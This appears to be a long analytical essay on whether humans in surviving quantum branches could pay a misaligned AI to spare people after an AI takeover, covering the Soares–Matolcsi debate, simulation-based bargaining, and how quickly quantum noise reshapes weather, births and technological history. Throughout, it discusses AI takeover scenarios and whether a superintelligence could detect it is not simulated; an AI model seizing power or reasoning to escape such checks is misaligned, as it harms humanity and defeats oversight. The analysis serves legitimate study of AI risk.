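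After a takeover, Daniel's average for q is 0.34%, which is 17 times the threshold of 1 in 5,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the contested case, which by then has a probability of less than 1%. An AI that had to decide before it knew q might still accept, as Ben's AI would, if it expected survivors to pay a millionth regardless of q. An AI that worked out q first would refuse 99.4% of the time.

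Daniel's credence in the contested case could be far below 1%. If his career would shift the odds in that case by 1 in 10,000, a credence of one in a million would give the same average effect. So the argument shows that Soares needs to take contested worlds slightly seriously, which he does, but not that they are common among the worlds where AI wins.

To show that survivors could pay in most of those worlds, Matolcsi and Greenblatt would have to argue that even in the hard case one person's work can help a little, so q can't be as low as 2^-100. Soares can consistently answer that in the hard case nobody's work helps even that much. This doesn't require extreme confidence that the hard case is true, only the belief that success would be that rare if it were.

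A share of 2^-75 may also be less extreme than it sounds. Suppose success depends on many small, independent accidents whose total effect follows a bell curve, and humanity succeeds if the total passes some threshold. If the average branch falls 3.5 standard deviations short of the threshold, about 1 branch in 5,000 succeeds. If it falls 9.9 short, the share is 2^-75. In this model, a world that could not buy a star is less than three times as far from success as one that could pay for a year's delay.

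The bell curve leaves out single large accidents, such as Matolcsi's war over Taiwan. If an event like that happened in one branch in a thousand and led to success one time in five, it would by itself bring q up to 1 in 5,000. But if people couldn't solve alignment even with decades more work, the resulting halt in chip production would only postpone the takeover.

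## From what moment should the branches be counted?

The share of branches in which humans survive depends on the moment from which we count, even though the multiverse is the same. If an AI has just won in one branch, humans survived in hardly any of the branches that split from it in the last hour. The branches that split from it since 1975 include ones with different presidents, engineers and companies, and humans perhaps survived in a good number of them.

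The share q counted from today is the weighted average of the shares counted from each of tomorrow's branches, so q rises in branches where the day goes well and falls in those where it goes badly. An AI that has won is in a branch where alignment failed, so it will usually find a higher q the further back it counts from, although q can also rise for a while in a history that ends in failure. An earlier branch point therefore usually means more payers. Soares and Matolcsi disagree about how many more, and about what those payers would do for people they split from long ago.

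### Minutes, years, decades, centuries

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares and Matolcsi argued for a while about different moments without realizing it. Soares had written that the people who literally die can only be saved by versions of themselves who split off "close to the last minute". Matolcsi took this to mean the final sixty seconds and couldn't see why they mattered. Soares had meant the phrase loosely, for whatever branch point Matolcsi had in mind.

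Soares and Matolcsi agree that almost no branches survive if the count starts in the last minutes. Soares describes people who have seen the skies darken and can hear self-replicating factories coming toward them. By then, they would survive only in branches where some fantastically unlikely accident saved them. Matolcsi accepts that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined" at that stage.

Matolcsi and Soares disagree most about the last few years before a takeover. Matolcsi was surprised that anyone would think success was 75 bits away five years before one, because the world seems more chaotic than that to him. Soares thinks such a gap is much more likely over years than over decades, but he doesn't know when the points of no return come. He guesses they come weeks, months or years before the end, not decades.

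They mostly agree again if the branches are counted from fifty years back. Soares accepts that decades of chance produce a different population, which 75 bits of luck would very likely be enough to save. This concession is smaller than it sounds, because survivors in a 2^-75 share of the branches still couldn't buy a star. Soares hasn't thought much about what fraction of these other populations would succeed. He says he has no idea how much luck it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science, or how many such routes there might be.

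Matolcsi suggests counting branches from about 200 years ago rather than from the present, because the AI only needs to believe that some civilization like ours succeeded and had the idea of paying. Several people on our Earth have had the idea. He thinks having it only requires that some people in the successful civilization were unsure beforehand whether they would succeed, which should be common. Soares agrees that the odds improve as the branch point moves back, probably "pretty drastically" once it passes the points of no return.

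Neither of them estimates q with branches counted from the 1820s. Over two centuries, different people would be born in different branches, which would change who builds AI and how carefully, but the facts about algorithms would be the same. If those facts make alignment too hard for any human population, counting from an earlier moment adds no surviving worlds that could pay the AI.

### The cost of going back

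Soares sees three problems with relying on survivors who split off long ago. They probably care most about populations close to their own, such as versions of themselves that almost died. They have a huge number of doomed populations to help. And they have trouble telling civilizations that existed and died from ones that never existed.

The ratio q/(1 − q) already accounts for the number of doomed populations, since having a billion of them for every surviving one just means that q is about one in a billion. The people in each surviving branch don't have to trade with all the AIs, either. As with AIs that want different things, they can spin what Matolcsi calls "a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up.

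If survivors favor close relatives, the people who nearly were them, strangers get less, but the reduction is probably small compared with what an earlier branch point adds. Strangers lose one bit if survivors spend half of their rescue budget on close relatives, and ten bits if survivors give strangers only a thousandth of it. Matolcsi asked Soares to suppose that q is 2^-75 counting from now but one in a million counting from 40 years ago. Moving the branch point back would then multiply the surviving share by 2^55 (about 36 quadrillion). Greenblatt guesses that survivors who split off 35 years ago would value us at least a tenth as much as if they had just split off (a loss of at most a little over three bits), because many people over 50 exist in both branches and care about the other versions of themselves and their children.

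The AI can also add up the offers from all branch points instead of choosing one. If our closest copies have a share of 2^-75 and give up everything they own, their offer comes to a twentieth of a star. If distant cousins have a share of one in a billion and give up only a billionth of what they own, their offer comes to 2,000 stars. So the survivors who matter most could be quite distant and give up only a tiny fraction of what they own, as long as their payments go to AIs that exist.

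### Thirty coins

Soares's remaining problem, that distant survivors may not know whom to pay, is the most serious. He explains it with dath ilan, a fictional Earth invented by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose people are far more competent than we are. Suppose one branch in a billion looks like dath ilan and nearly always survives, and the others look like our Earth and nearly always fail. The people of dath ilan want to help everyone. They flip 30 quantum coins, which can land in about a billion ways, and use the result to choose one dead civilization. They spend a millionth of their resources on it, either paying the AI that killed it or simulating its people themselves.

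The coins land differently in different branches of dath ilan, so each dead civilization comes up in about a billionth of them. On average, each one gets a billionth of a millionth of a universe, or one part in 10^15. (Soares says a quintillionth, but his figures multiply to a quadrillionth.) That is about two million of the 2 × 10^21 reachable stars. It is too little to make up for a year's delay, which would lose the AI 200,000 times as much, but more than enough to compensate it for reviving people on one star.

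This assumes that the people of dath ilan have a list of the dead, but they would have to guess which civilizations existed from among all those that plausibly could have. Soares compares the real civilizations to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. It is easy to pick a random point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to pick a point on a real curve.

He also compares the problem to a gas that started out squeezed into one corner of a box. Someone who measures its pressure and temperature 13 billion years later can easily describe an arrangement of molecules that fits her measurements. But almost none of the arrangements that fit would return to the corner if time ran in reverse. To find the ones that would, she would more or less have to simulate the gas from the beginning.

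Suppose the survivors narrow the possibilities as far as they can, but plausible civilizations still outnumber real ones by 2^b to 1. Then only one payment in 2^b goes to a civilization that really existed. Soares guesses that b would be at least 50 even if a distant branch of humanity spent stars' worth of resources on the question, and he thinks it could easily be 1,000. The table shows how much would reach each dead civilization in the dath ilan example.

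| Uncertainty about who died | Survivors pay a millionth | Survivors pay everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million stars | 2 trillion stars |
| 21 bits | 1 star | 1 million stars |
| 50 bits | 2 billionths of a star | 1/560 of a star |
| 1,000 bits | far less than an atom | far less than an atom |

One star is about 1/2^71 of the reachable universe, or 71 bits. The rarity of dath ilan uses up 30 of those bits, and paying only a millionth of the survivors' resources uses up another 20, which leaves 21 bits for mistakes about who died. Giving up everything would leave 41 bits, so Soares is right that survivors with 50 bits of uncertainty couldn't buy a star, provided that every wrong guess is a wasted payment.

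### Do wrong guesses waste the payment?

Matolcsi argues that the survivors only need to run simulations that an AI can't tell apart from reality, and that the simulated Earths don't have to match any Earth that existed. He asks us to imagine a universe that contains just two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. They live in very different worlds, one of which is a simulation, and neither AI knows which. God tells both that if the simulated AI gives up a planet, it will get ten real ones, and that if the real AI gives up a planet, it will get nothing in return. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the simulated AI is nothing like the real one.

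Soares replied that the story depended on God, whereas a real AI would have to judge for itself how likely it was to be simulated. If the simulators can choose among 2^N plausible worlds, the chance that they chose the one the AI sees is about 2^-N, so the AI should be almost certain that its world is real.

But the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. It observes the strength of gravity on its planet, the number of eyes its makers have, and the name of the head of the company that built it. Real physics may almost never produce that combination, but the AI can't know this, so each detail is as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one. Matolcsi supposed that half of civilizations align their AI and that each of these runs two simulated takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so the AI should think there is a 2/3 chance that it is simulated, whatever details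 it sees.

They didn't settle this in the thread, so Matolcsi proposed a bet, and Soares changed his mind while they were negotiating the terms. In a follow-up comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he calls his own argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He now accepts that misaligned AIs should take the deal even if the survivors' guesses are very uncertain, as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs in them don't have predictably different values from real ones. If all these AIs spare the humans, the real ones lose a little and the simulated ones gain more, so an AI that could be either expects to benefit. The b bits of uncertainty drop out of the calculation. He still thinks the simulations add little to what aliens could do by buying people from an AI.

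This reply answers the objection for an AI that can't tell whether its world is real, but a more capable AI might be able to tell. A commenter, dxu, pointed out that most of the worlds the survivors might simulate never get simulated. An ideal reasoner could work out which worlds physics produces and which of those some survivor has copied. If its own world was real and had no copies, it would know that it wasn't in a simulation. dxu admitted that it was unclear how far this applies to reasoners with limited computing power. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence, and that if nobody can, the survivors' purchasing power "drops dramatically", except with nearby aliens.

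I think both sides have a point here, and it depends on when the AI commits itself.

Matolcsi's plan asks an AI to commit itself just after it takes over, when it can't yet calculate which worlds physics produces. If it waits until it can do the calculation, it may find that it is real and that no simulator has copied its world.

Even then, the survivors wouldn't need to know exactly who died. A paperclip maximizer values paperclips wherever they are, so it makes no difference to the AI whether the survivors have the right Earth in mind when they make them. The survivors do need to know how often takeovers lead to paperclips, and whether paperclip AIs that know their world is real spare people. Most of Soares's 1,000 bits might concern faces, weather and street names, which don't affect the price. The bits about what AIs want do affect it. There may be few of these if AIs tend toward a small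 number of goals, and many if each AI wants its own arrangement of molecules. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

The reply also leaves the survivors no richer, so the paying threshold is the same as before.

It also does nothing for survivors who would rather simulate the dead themselves than bargain with the AI. The commenter habryka thought this would be much easier. But if the survivors guess wrong, they create people who never lived, and the people who died stay dead. Another commenter, avturchin, argued that the mistakes cancel out, because a wrong model of us is a correct model of somebody else, and somebody else's wrong model is a correct model of us. That would work if the guesses were spread across civilizations in the same way as the real dead. Soares's point about the disk is that they wouldn't be, and that most wrong guesses wouldn't match anyone who had lived.

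### Are the payers "us"?

Soares guesses that surviving versions of the people who die are too rare to buy a star, "which rules out us being the ones who save us". Whether that is true depends on who counts as "us". Greenblatt suggested that someone who cares about genetic copies could count branches from birth, and someone who cares about life experiences could count them from about age 16. Matolcsi pointed out that two years from now, most branches that start today will contain a person with his memories and his ID card, and that by most definitions this person will be him.

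Soares thinks people are much fussier than that about who counts as them. He once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that a different person would get to eat it. He concedes that it is easier to argue that someone with your genes and childhood, whose path split from yours many years ago, will wake up in a simulation and learn that aliens rescued them. But he doesn't think it is very honest to present this as your own survival.

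That complaint is fair when the survivors simulate the dead. It doesn't apply when they pay an AI to leave people alone, because the people who live are the ones who were on that Earth all along. They don't need to be the same people as the payers, just as a hostage doesn't need to be the person who pays the ransom.

How much credit we could take for the rescue depends on who pays. Matolcsi argued that our decision to pay if we win is linked to the decisions of luckier people who think as we do, so in a sense our decision helps to save us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, thought the child deserved no credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for dath ilan but not for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions should be strongly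 correlated with ours.

The moment from which branches are counted also affects whether survivors would pay. A 60-year-old in a surviving branch that split off 20 years ago may remember being afraid, and may care about the other version of her daughter. People in a branch that split off 200 years ago share no living relatives with us, so they would have to pay out of charity or as insurance. Matolcsi says that if he rewrote the essay he would emphasize insurance more, as a contract between young civilizations that don't yet know their chances. He admits that the most competent civilizations lose their incentive to take part once they learn how competent they are. The hope is that they will honor a contract they would have wanted before they knew.

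So Matolcsi is right that, for the AI, any civilization likely to have the same idea will do. But having the idea is easier than paying to carry it out, and the civilizations most likely to survive may have had the least reason to be afraid.

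## How quickly does quantum noise change human events?

Counting from an earlier moment adds payers only because branches that split long ago have had time to grow apart. When two branches split, they may differ only in whether an air molecule bounced left or right. Such a difference can't affect whether humanity survives until it grows into differences in weather, health, births or decisions. The speed of that growth limits how much luck can still affect humanity's survival before an AI takes over.

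### From a molecule to an eddy

A small difference between two copies of a chaotic system keeps doubling until the copies are no more alike than two states of the system picked at random. Suppose a difference starts at 10^-12 of its full size and doubles every day. Forty doublings multiply it by about 1.1 × 10^12, so it reaches full size in about 40 days. A difference that starts a thousand times smaller needs only about ten more doublings, so it takes about 50 days.

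Air is faster than this, because it contains eddies of many sizes and the small ones turn over more quickly. A tiny difference soon scrambles the smallest eddies, which disturb slightly larger ones, and so on up to the largest. In ordinary turbulence, turnover time is proportional to the two-thirds power of an eddy's size, so an eddy half as wide turns over in 63% of the time. If the disturbance takes a time T to spread from eddies of half the largest size to the largest, it takes T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) to spread through all the sizes, or about 2.7T, however small the smallest eddies are. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz recognized in 1969 that such a flow has a fixed horizon, so beyond a certain point, making the initial disturbance smaller doesn't delay its large-scale effects.

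Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* that the random jostling of molecules may be enough to start differences that spread from small eddies to large ones. Nobody can simulate every eddy in real wind, so they used a shell model, which tracks a single velocity for each size of eddy, with each size half the one before. They ran it many times from the same starting state, with different random jostling each time. Although the jostling is so weak that physicists normally leave it out of the equations, the runs diverged, first in the smallest eddies and then in larger ones.

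In the shell model of turbulence that Bandak and colleagues used, an eddy of size ℓ became random after about 3.4 × ε^(-1/3) × ℓ^(2/3) seconds, where ε is the rate at which the flow turns its energy into heat. With their value for the lowest kilometer of the atmosphere (0.04 m²/s³), that is 2 seconds for an eddy 10 centimeters across and 17 minutes for one a kilometer across. The strength of the jostling hardly affects these times. The researchers concede that the full equations of fluid motion might behave differently from the shell model.

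Jostling matters for this report's question only if it differs between branches. If molecules followed definite paths, as planets do, nobody would know those paths, but they would be the same in every branch that starts from now. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how soon quantum uncertainty takes over instead. They treat molecules as billiard balls. Under the uncertainty principle no ball can have both an exact position and an exact sideways momentum, so there is always some doubt about where it will strike the next ball. After n collisions that doubt has grown to

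Δb × (1 + 2l/r)^n,

where Δb is the smallest initial doubt that quantum mechanics allows, l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius of a ball. Once the doubt is as large as r, even the identity of the next ball is open.

On a billiard table, Δb is about 5 × 10^-17 meters and each collision multiplies it by 70, so eight collisions are enough. Bumper cars need 25, and water molecules need less than one. In air, where a molecule collides about once every billionth of a second, the uncertainty is already 18 times the molecule's radius before its next collision. *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Saunders 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from decoherence theory. Colliding molecules constantly enter superpositions of different paths, which stop interfering almost at once, so branching is "enormous, rapid and ubiquitous" for everyday amounts of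 matter.

### From an eddy to the weather

Weather systems are thousands of times larger than a kilometer, and differences take much longer to reach them. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the limit of day-to-day forecasting at about two weeks. They ran the European weather center's 9-kilometer model, and they used a 3-kilometer American model in identical-twin experiments, which start one model twice from almost the same state and measure how the two runs diverge. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, forecasts are now reliable for nine or ten days, and new technology could add four or five more.

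Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods and experiments of Zhang's group. The group answered in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) that the gain of up to five days assumes a nearly perfect model and starting errors about a tenth of today's. If cutting starting errors tenfold gains five days, errors double every day and a half. This is consistent with *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, which cites Lorenz for a maximum doubling time of two days for large weather systems.

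Quantum differences start out far smaller than a forecaster's measurement errors, so they take somewhat longer to grow into different weather. The most relevant estimates collected in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) come from twin runs of models fine enough to represent storm clouds. In those runs, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Three weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long two branches take to develop unrelated weather.

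Vonich and Hakim themselves think the atmosphere may be predictable for longer. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its 2020 forecasts to match the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days and still had some skill at 33 days. But the adjustments may partly cancel GraphCast's mistakes, since the same starting conditions reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Vonich and Hakim also ran GraphCast on a grid of about 110 kilometers, which is too coarse to include small eddies.

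The missing eddies probably explain much of the extra skill. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. Networks given only coarse data on the large variables forecast them well, and small errors grew slowly. Networks given all the data forecast about seven times worse, and small errors grew rapidly, as they do in the toy atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time has skill for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for 2.0 days. Two models that both average away the small eddies will stay alike longer than two real atmospheres would. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that physics-based models also have shortcomings, so disagreement with them does not prove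 a machine-learning model wrong.

The answer would not change much if small differences in the atmosphere grew more slowly. The slowest growth that Vonich and Hakim mention is a doubling time of five days, from a 1966 model. At that rate, a difference of 10^-12 would still reach full size in 200 days.

The time scale also determines whether a forecast probability matches the share of branches in which the event happens. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, she is mostly uncertain about the state of today's atmosphere. It will rain in nearly all of the branches that split off this morning, or in almost none of them. For a day two months from now, the same 30% reflects almost entirely quantum uncertainty, and it will rain in about 30% of the branches.

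### Coins and nerves

Albrecht and Phillips also claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. Their main example is the coin flip. The timing of signals in human nerves varies by about a millisecond, which neuroscientists attribute to ion channels, gates in the nerve cell that open and close at random as the surrounding water jostles them. Albrecht and Phillips imagine a hand that moves upward at 5 meters per second and flips a coin one centimeter wide, adding another 5 meters per second. The coin makes about 640 turns per second. Timing errors in the toss and the catch together change its flight time by about 0.7 milliseconds, or 0.45 of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips round this to half a turn, enough to make the result completely random.

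These figures are generous. For a coin 2.4 centimeters wide, the size of a US quarter, and speeds of 2 meters per second, the same formula gives 0.075 of a turn. Nerve timing would then change the result of roughly one toss in eight, and the other seven would land the same way in almost every branch that split off just before the toss. Albrecht and Phillips say they neglected significant factors, and unsteadiness in how hard the thumb pushes might make up the difference. If the branches had split a month earlier, quantum noise could easily have changed when the toss happened, or whether it happened at all.

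In *The quantum coin toss* (Physics World, 2013), the philosopher David Papineau called the claim probably correct but not very surprising, since devices such as Geiger counters already show that small chance events can have big results. Albrecht noted in 2022 on *Origin of Probabilities*, a web page about the work, that physicists had been tracing the randomness of heat to quantum mechanics since at least 1959. The statistician William Briggs rejects the idea of physical randomness. He argues in *Comment On “Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse”* that probabilities measure what people know and do not cause events, but this objection does not affect the calculation about molecules.

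The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample. Albrecht and Phillips answer that the bet is fair only because nobody chose the position with the digit's value in mind. They say the choice depended on somebody's nerves or a roulette wheel, so quantum noise made it random. They may be right about the bet, but once somebody has chosen the position, the digit there is the same in every branch.

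Their claim also excludes a scientist's credence in competing theories, which they describe as a state of mind. Much of the doubt about whether alignment is hard is of this kind.

### Births, accidents and illnesses

Conception is probably the everyday event most sensitive to small disturbances. Tens or hundreds of millions of sperm each carry their own selection of the father's genes, and usually at most one fertilizes an egg. A delay of a second or a change of position rearranges all of them, and water molecules jostle each one directly. If two branches split even an hour before a conception, the child will very probably be different in each. If they split weeks before, the couple may conceive in a different month, from a different egg, or not at all. The affected children are born about nine months later and take another two decades or so to do much to change the world.

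Road accidents also depend on timing. A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers its own length in a third of a second, so a small delay can turn a collision into a near miss. Noise in the nerves rarely causes a delay that long at once, but daily life magnifies shorter ones. A driver who reaches a traffic light slightly late may wait a minute, and then meet everyone else a minute later. Within several days, the crashes in two branches probably involve mostly different people, although on the same dangerous roads. This is a guess, but different weather would have the same effect within a month.

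Infections follow a similar pattern, because catching a virus depends on who stood near whom. Cancer is slower, because although it begins with DNA damage in single cells, which is about as directly a product of molecular chance as anything in medicine, a tumor can take many years to cause illness. If someone is going to die of cancer in two years, the tumor has probably already started, so she has it in every branch that splits off today.

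When a person is evenly balanced between two options, a millisecond of noise may tip the choice within seconds. A considered decision involves many nerve cells, whose noise partly cancels out, and someone with strong reasons will usually choose the same way in nearly every branch. If she does choose differently, it is more likely because her circumstances differed, for example because she met a different colleague or read a different article.

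| What differs | Rough time after the split | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between evenly balanced options | seconds | millisecond noise in nerves |
| Eddies a kilometer across | 20 minutes | shell model of turbulence |
| Which child a couple conceives | hours | competition between sperm |
| Who is in a road accident | days | accumulated delays |
| The weather across a continent | 3 weeks | twin runs of weather models |
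| Who catches an infection | weeks | changed contacts |
| Who falls ill with cancer | years to decades | slow growth of tumors |

### Possible, common and easy to imagine

Almost anything that the laws of physics permit happens in some branch. Suppose a computer gives a wrong answer only if 200 particular bits in its memory flip during the same calculation, each with one chance in 10^12. This happens in some branches, but their share is 10^-2400, which makes them almost 8,000 bits away. Likewise, humanity almost certainly survives in some branch, whatever the facts about alignment, but survivors as rare as this could not pay for anything.

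An event has appreciable weight only if quantum noise reaches it in time and nothing corrects the noise on the way. Computers correct noise by design, and institutions do something similar when they replace a sick director with a deputy who has the same instructions.

When people say that something could easily have happened, they usually mean that they can imagine it without changing much else about the world. That tells us little about the share of quantum branches in which it happens. A woman who takes the train every morning could easily have driven today, since her car was outside with a full tank. But if her habit is strong, she drives in very few of the branches that split off last night. A family with a son instead of a daughter can seem very different, yet the son is born in about half of the branches that split off the day before the conception. A safer decision at an AI company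 may be like the drive to work, rare among the branches even though everyone involved could have chosen it.

### After days, years and decades

A few days after a split, both branches contain the same people, with the same jobs, opinions and chronic diseases. Some people have had different accidents and conversations, and local showers may differ, but the larger weather systems are still much the same.

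A year after two branches split, their weather is unrelated, all the babies under about three months old are different, and many of the year's infections and accidental deaths have happened to different people. Nearly everybody alive before the split is still alive in both branches, and most are still doing what they were doing before.

After twenty years, the two branches have no one under about 19 in common. The median age of the world's population is about 31, so after a little over thirty years, roughly half of the people alive in one branch have no counterpart in the other. After fifty years, most people of working age have no counterpart.

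This matters for the disagreement between Soares and Matolcsi about the last few years before an AI takeover. If an AI takes over five years from now, differences in who is born can't help, because those people will still be small children. Any luck has to come through accidents, illnesses, weather and decisions among people who are already alive. Greenblatt's example, in which ten years of luck spares Soares an illness, is physically reasonable.

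Overall statistics can stay almost the same even when all of these details change. About 130 million babies are born each year. Two years after a split, the newborns in one branch are all different from those in the other, but the proportion of boys would typically differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Likewise, Chicago's July storms differ between the branches, but July is still warmer than January in both. In simulations by Bandak and colleagues, individual runs diverged, but the statistics of many runs were the same whichever kind of noise had caused the divergence.

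Success at alignment may be like the proportion of boys among newborns, which depends on so many small contributions that replacing all of them would barely change it. But if success depends on what a few people do in a particular month, a few weeks of quantum noise might be enough to change the outcome.

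## Is the way advanced AI gets built a matter of accident?

Philosophers of history call an outcome contingent if it depended on small things that could have gone differently. In *Historical contingency* (1997), Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed that events range from contingent to necessary according to how sensitive they are to earlier conditions, with the most sensitive being the most contingent. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its resting place is close to necessary. A marble balanced on a ridge can roll into either valley, and a slight breeze can decide which. Gravity causes both results, which is why Ben-Menahem distinguishes being caused from being necessary.

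Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, describe two senses in which the philosopher of biology John Beatty uses the word "contingent". An event is contingent on an earlier one if it causally depended on it, and contingent in itself if it might not have happened. Beatty's colleague Eric Desjardins adds probabilities. If a turning point has a 50% chance of going a certain way, and a particular result then has a 50% chance of following, the chance of reaching that result by this route is 25%. If something lowers the first chance to 20%, the overall chance falls to 10%.

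Beatty thinks that history matters in this way only if the future is open. Ereshefsky and Turner disagree, because people with incomplete knowledge would want to know how things came about even if nothing else had been possible. They are right about explanation, but cross-branch trade needs history to matter in Beatty's stronger sense, because an alternative that only seemed possible to people with incomplete knowledge didn't happen in any branch.

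An outcome can also be contingent in its details but fixed in its main features. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, who had also been working on a telephone. If Bell had been slightly delayed, Gray could have been credited with the invention, but the world would still have had telephones. Ben-Menahem argued in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) that how necessary an event is depends on how we describe it.

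Accident affects some aspects of advanced AI's arrival more than others. These aspects include whether anyone builds it, when, by what method, and under whose control and with how much caution.

### Whether anyone builds it

The best evidence that inventions don't depend on particular inventors is that several people often make the same one. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In two of their examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), five men claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six claimed to have been the first to run a railroad on electricity.

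Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) explains why this happens so often. When people suddenly want something new, many inventors try to supply it. When a component such as a battery becomes much cheaper, the same possibilities open to all of them. Most inventions are small steps beyond the last one, and the laws of physics allow only certain designs to work. All of this is true of AI, where many companies work from the same published research and buy similar chips.

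But a list of cases shows only that simultaneous invention is possible. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that also counted discoveries only one person made. In structural biology, where almost everyone deposits results in the same database, two or more teams independently worked on closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. At the US patent office, disputes over who invented something first affected at most 0.02% of applications.

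Suppose a scientist abandons an idea, and each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that someone else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important problems attract more people, which raises the yearly chance. If it is 10%, the chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust to such accidents, but minor ideas can be lost.

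Brian Potter found much higher rates in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), because he looked only at famous inventions. He took about 190 of them from the years 1800 to 1970 and searched for other people who had described or tried to build the same thing. He found some in 105 cases, and in 72 cases more than one effort had succeeded or come close. So Lemley goes too far in claiming that almost all significant inventions have more than one independent inventor, but many do. (Potter admits that it is often hard to tell whether two inventors were really independent.)

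Advanced AI is a well-known goal that people in several countries are spending enormous sums to reach. Clancy's figure of 10% a year applies to a whole field. If ten rival companies each independently had a 10% chance per year of finding some missing idea, the chance that none had found it after two years would be 12%.

In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly points out that proving inevitability would require rerunning history to see whether the result was the same. On the many-worlds view, history does run many times, but nobody can observe the other runs. Simultaneous inventions are a reasonable substitute for observing branches that split a few decades ago, since rival inventors, like recent branches, start from the same knowledge.

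Societies that had little contact with each other are a better comparison for older branch points. Clancy describes how the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and how the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem in an area where, he later learned, Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work.

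Societies diverged much further over thousands of years. A forum post, *How inevitable was modern human civilization*, notes that people invented agriculture independently in the Americas and the Old World, and that writing, metalworking and the state also arose more than once. One reader replied, however, that people in the Americas had wheels but put them only on toys. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *No True Scotland* that cases like these show that technology has more workable paths than we tend to assume. He mentions Cahokia, a large and complex society on the Mississippi that had no writing.

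Maas also points out that historians still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible, so we can't say which ancient societies might have had one. This is a good reason to doubt that advanced AI was inevitable 2,000 years ago. The disagreement matters less if the branches split about 200 years ago, as Matolcsi suggested, because Britain was already industrializing by then. If they split in 1990, advanced AI probably arrives in nearly every branch where civilization doesn't collapse first.

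### When it arrives

The date when advanced AI gets built is less firmly fixed, although large disturbances change it less than one might expect. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed this with 80,000 Hours in 2025. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that people could predict it years ahead, and AI models have improved with size about as predictably. After the Second World War, Germany and Japan returned to their earlier path of economic growth in less than a decade.

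Dafoe argues that such trends persist because of competition. He cites the well-known saying that new technology "merely opens the door", and adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group that adopts a useful technology gains on the others, who must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

Steady exponential growth in computation per dollar also limits how long an accident can delay advanced AI. Suppose building advanced AI takes a fixed amount of computation, and the price of computation halves every two years. A depression that cuts every AI budget to a tenth would delay it by log2(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or less than seven years.

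This assumes the price keeps falling, and it might not. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. A war over Taiwan could therefore interrupt the trend. So could a nuclear war, which has seemed close several times.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. The outcome depended on the clouds as well as on Petrov, though people often tell the story as if it depended only on him. The clouds were a matter of chance, so in most branches that split off a month or more earlier, the satellites probably raised no alarm that night.

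A war would also have required more than one mistake. Suppose that a false alarm like this happened in 1 branch in 20, that another officer would have reported it as real 1 time in 4, and that the Soviet leaders would then have launched 1 time in 10. A war would follow in 1 branch in 800. These numbers are invented, but they show how a frightening near-miss can be rare among branches and the disaster rarer still. Many such incidents over forty years of Cold War would increase the share of branches with a war.

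Most of these accidents would only postpone advanced AI. A delay could still matter a lot for alignment, because it would give researchers more time and put different people in charge.

### By what method

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting billions of numbers. Paul Werbos described the standard procedure for making these adjustments in 1974, and others rediscovered it in the 1980s. Many histories date the current boom to a neural network from Toronto that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but a group in Switzerland had won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a similar network the year before. Both groups used graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. If either group had given up, someone else would almost certainly have built a similar network within a few years.

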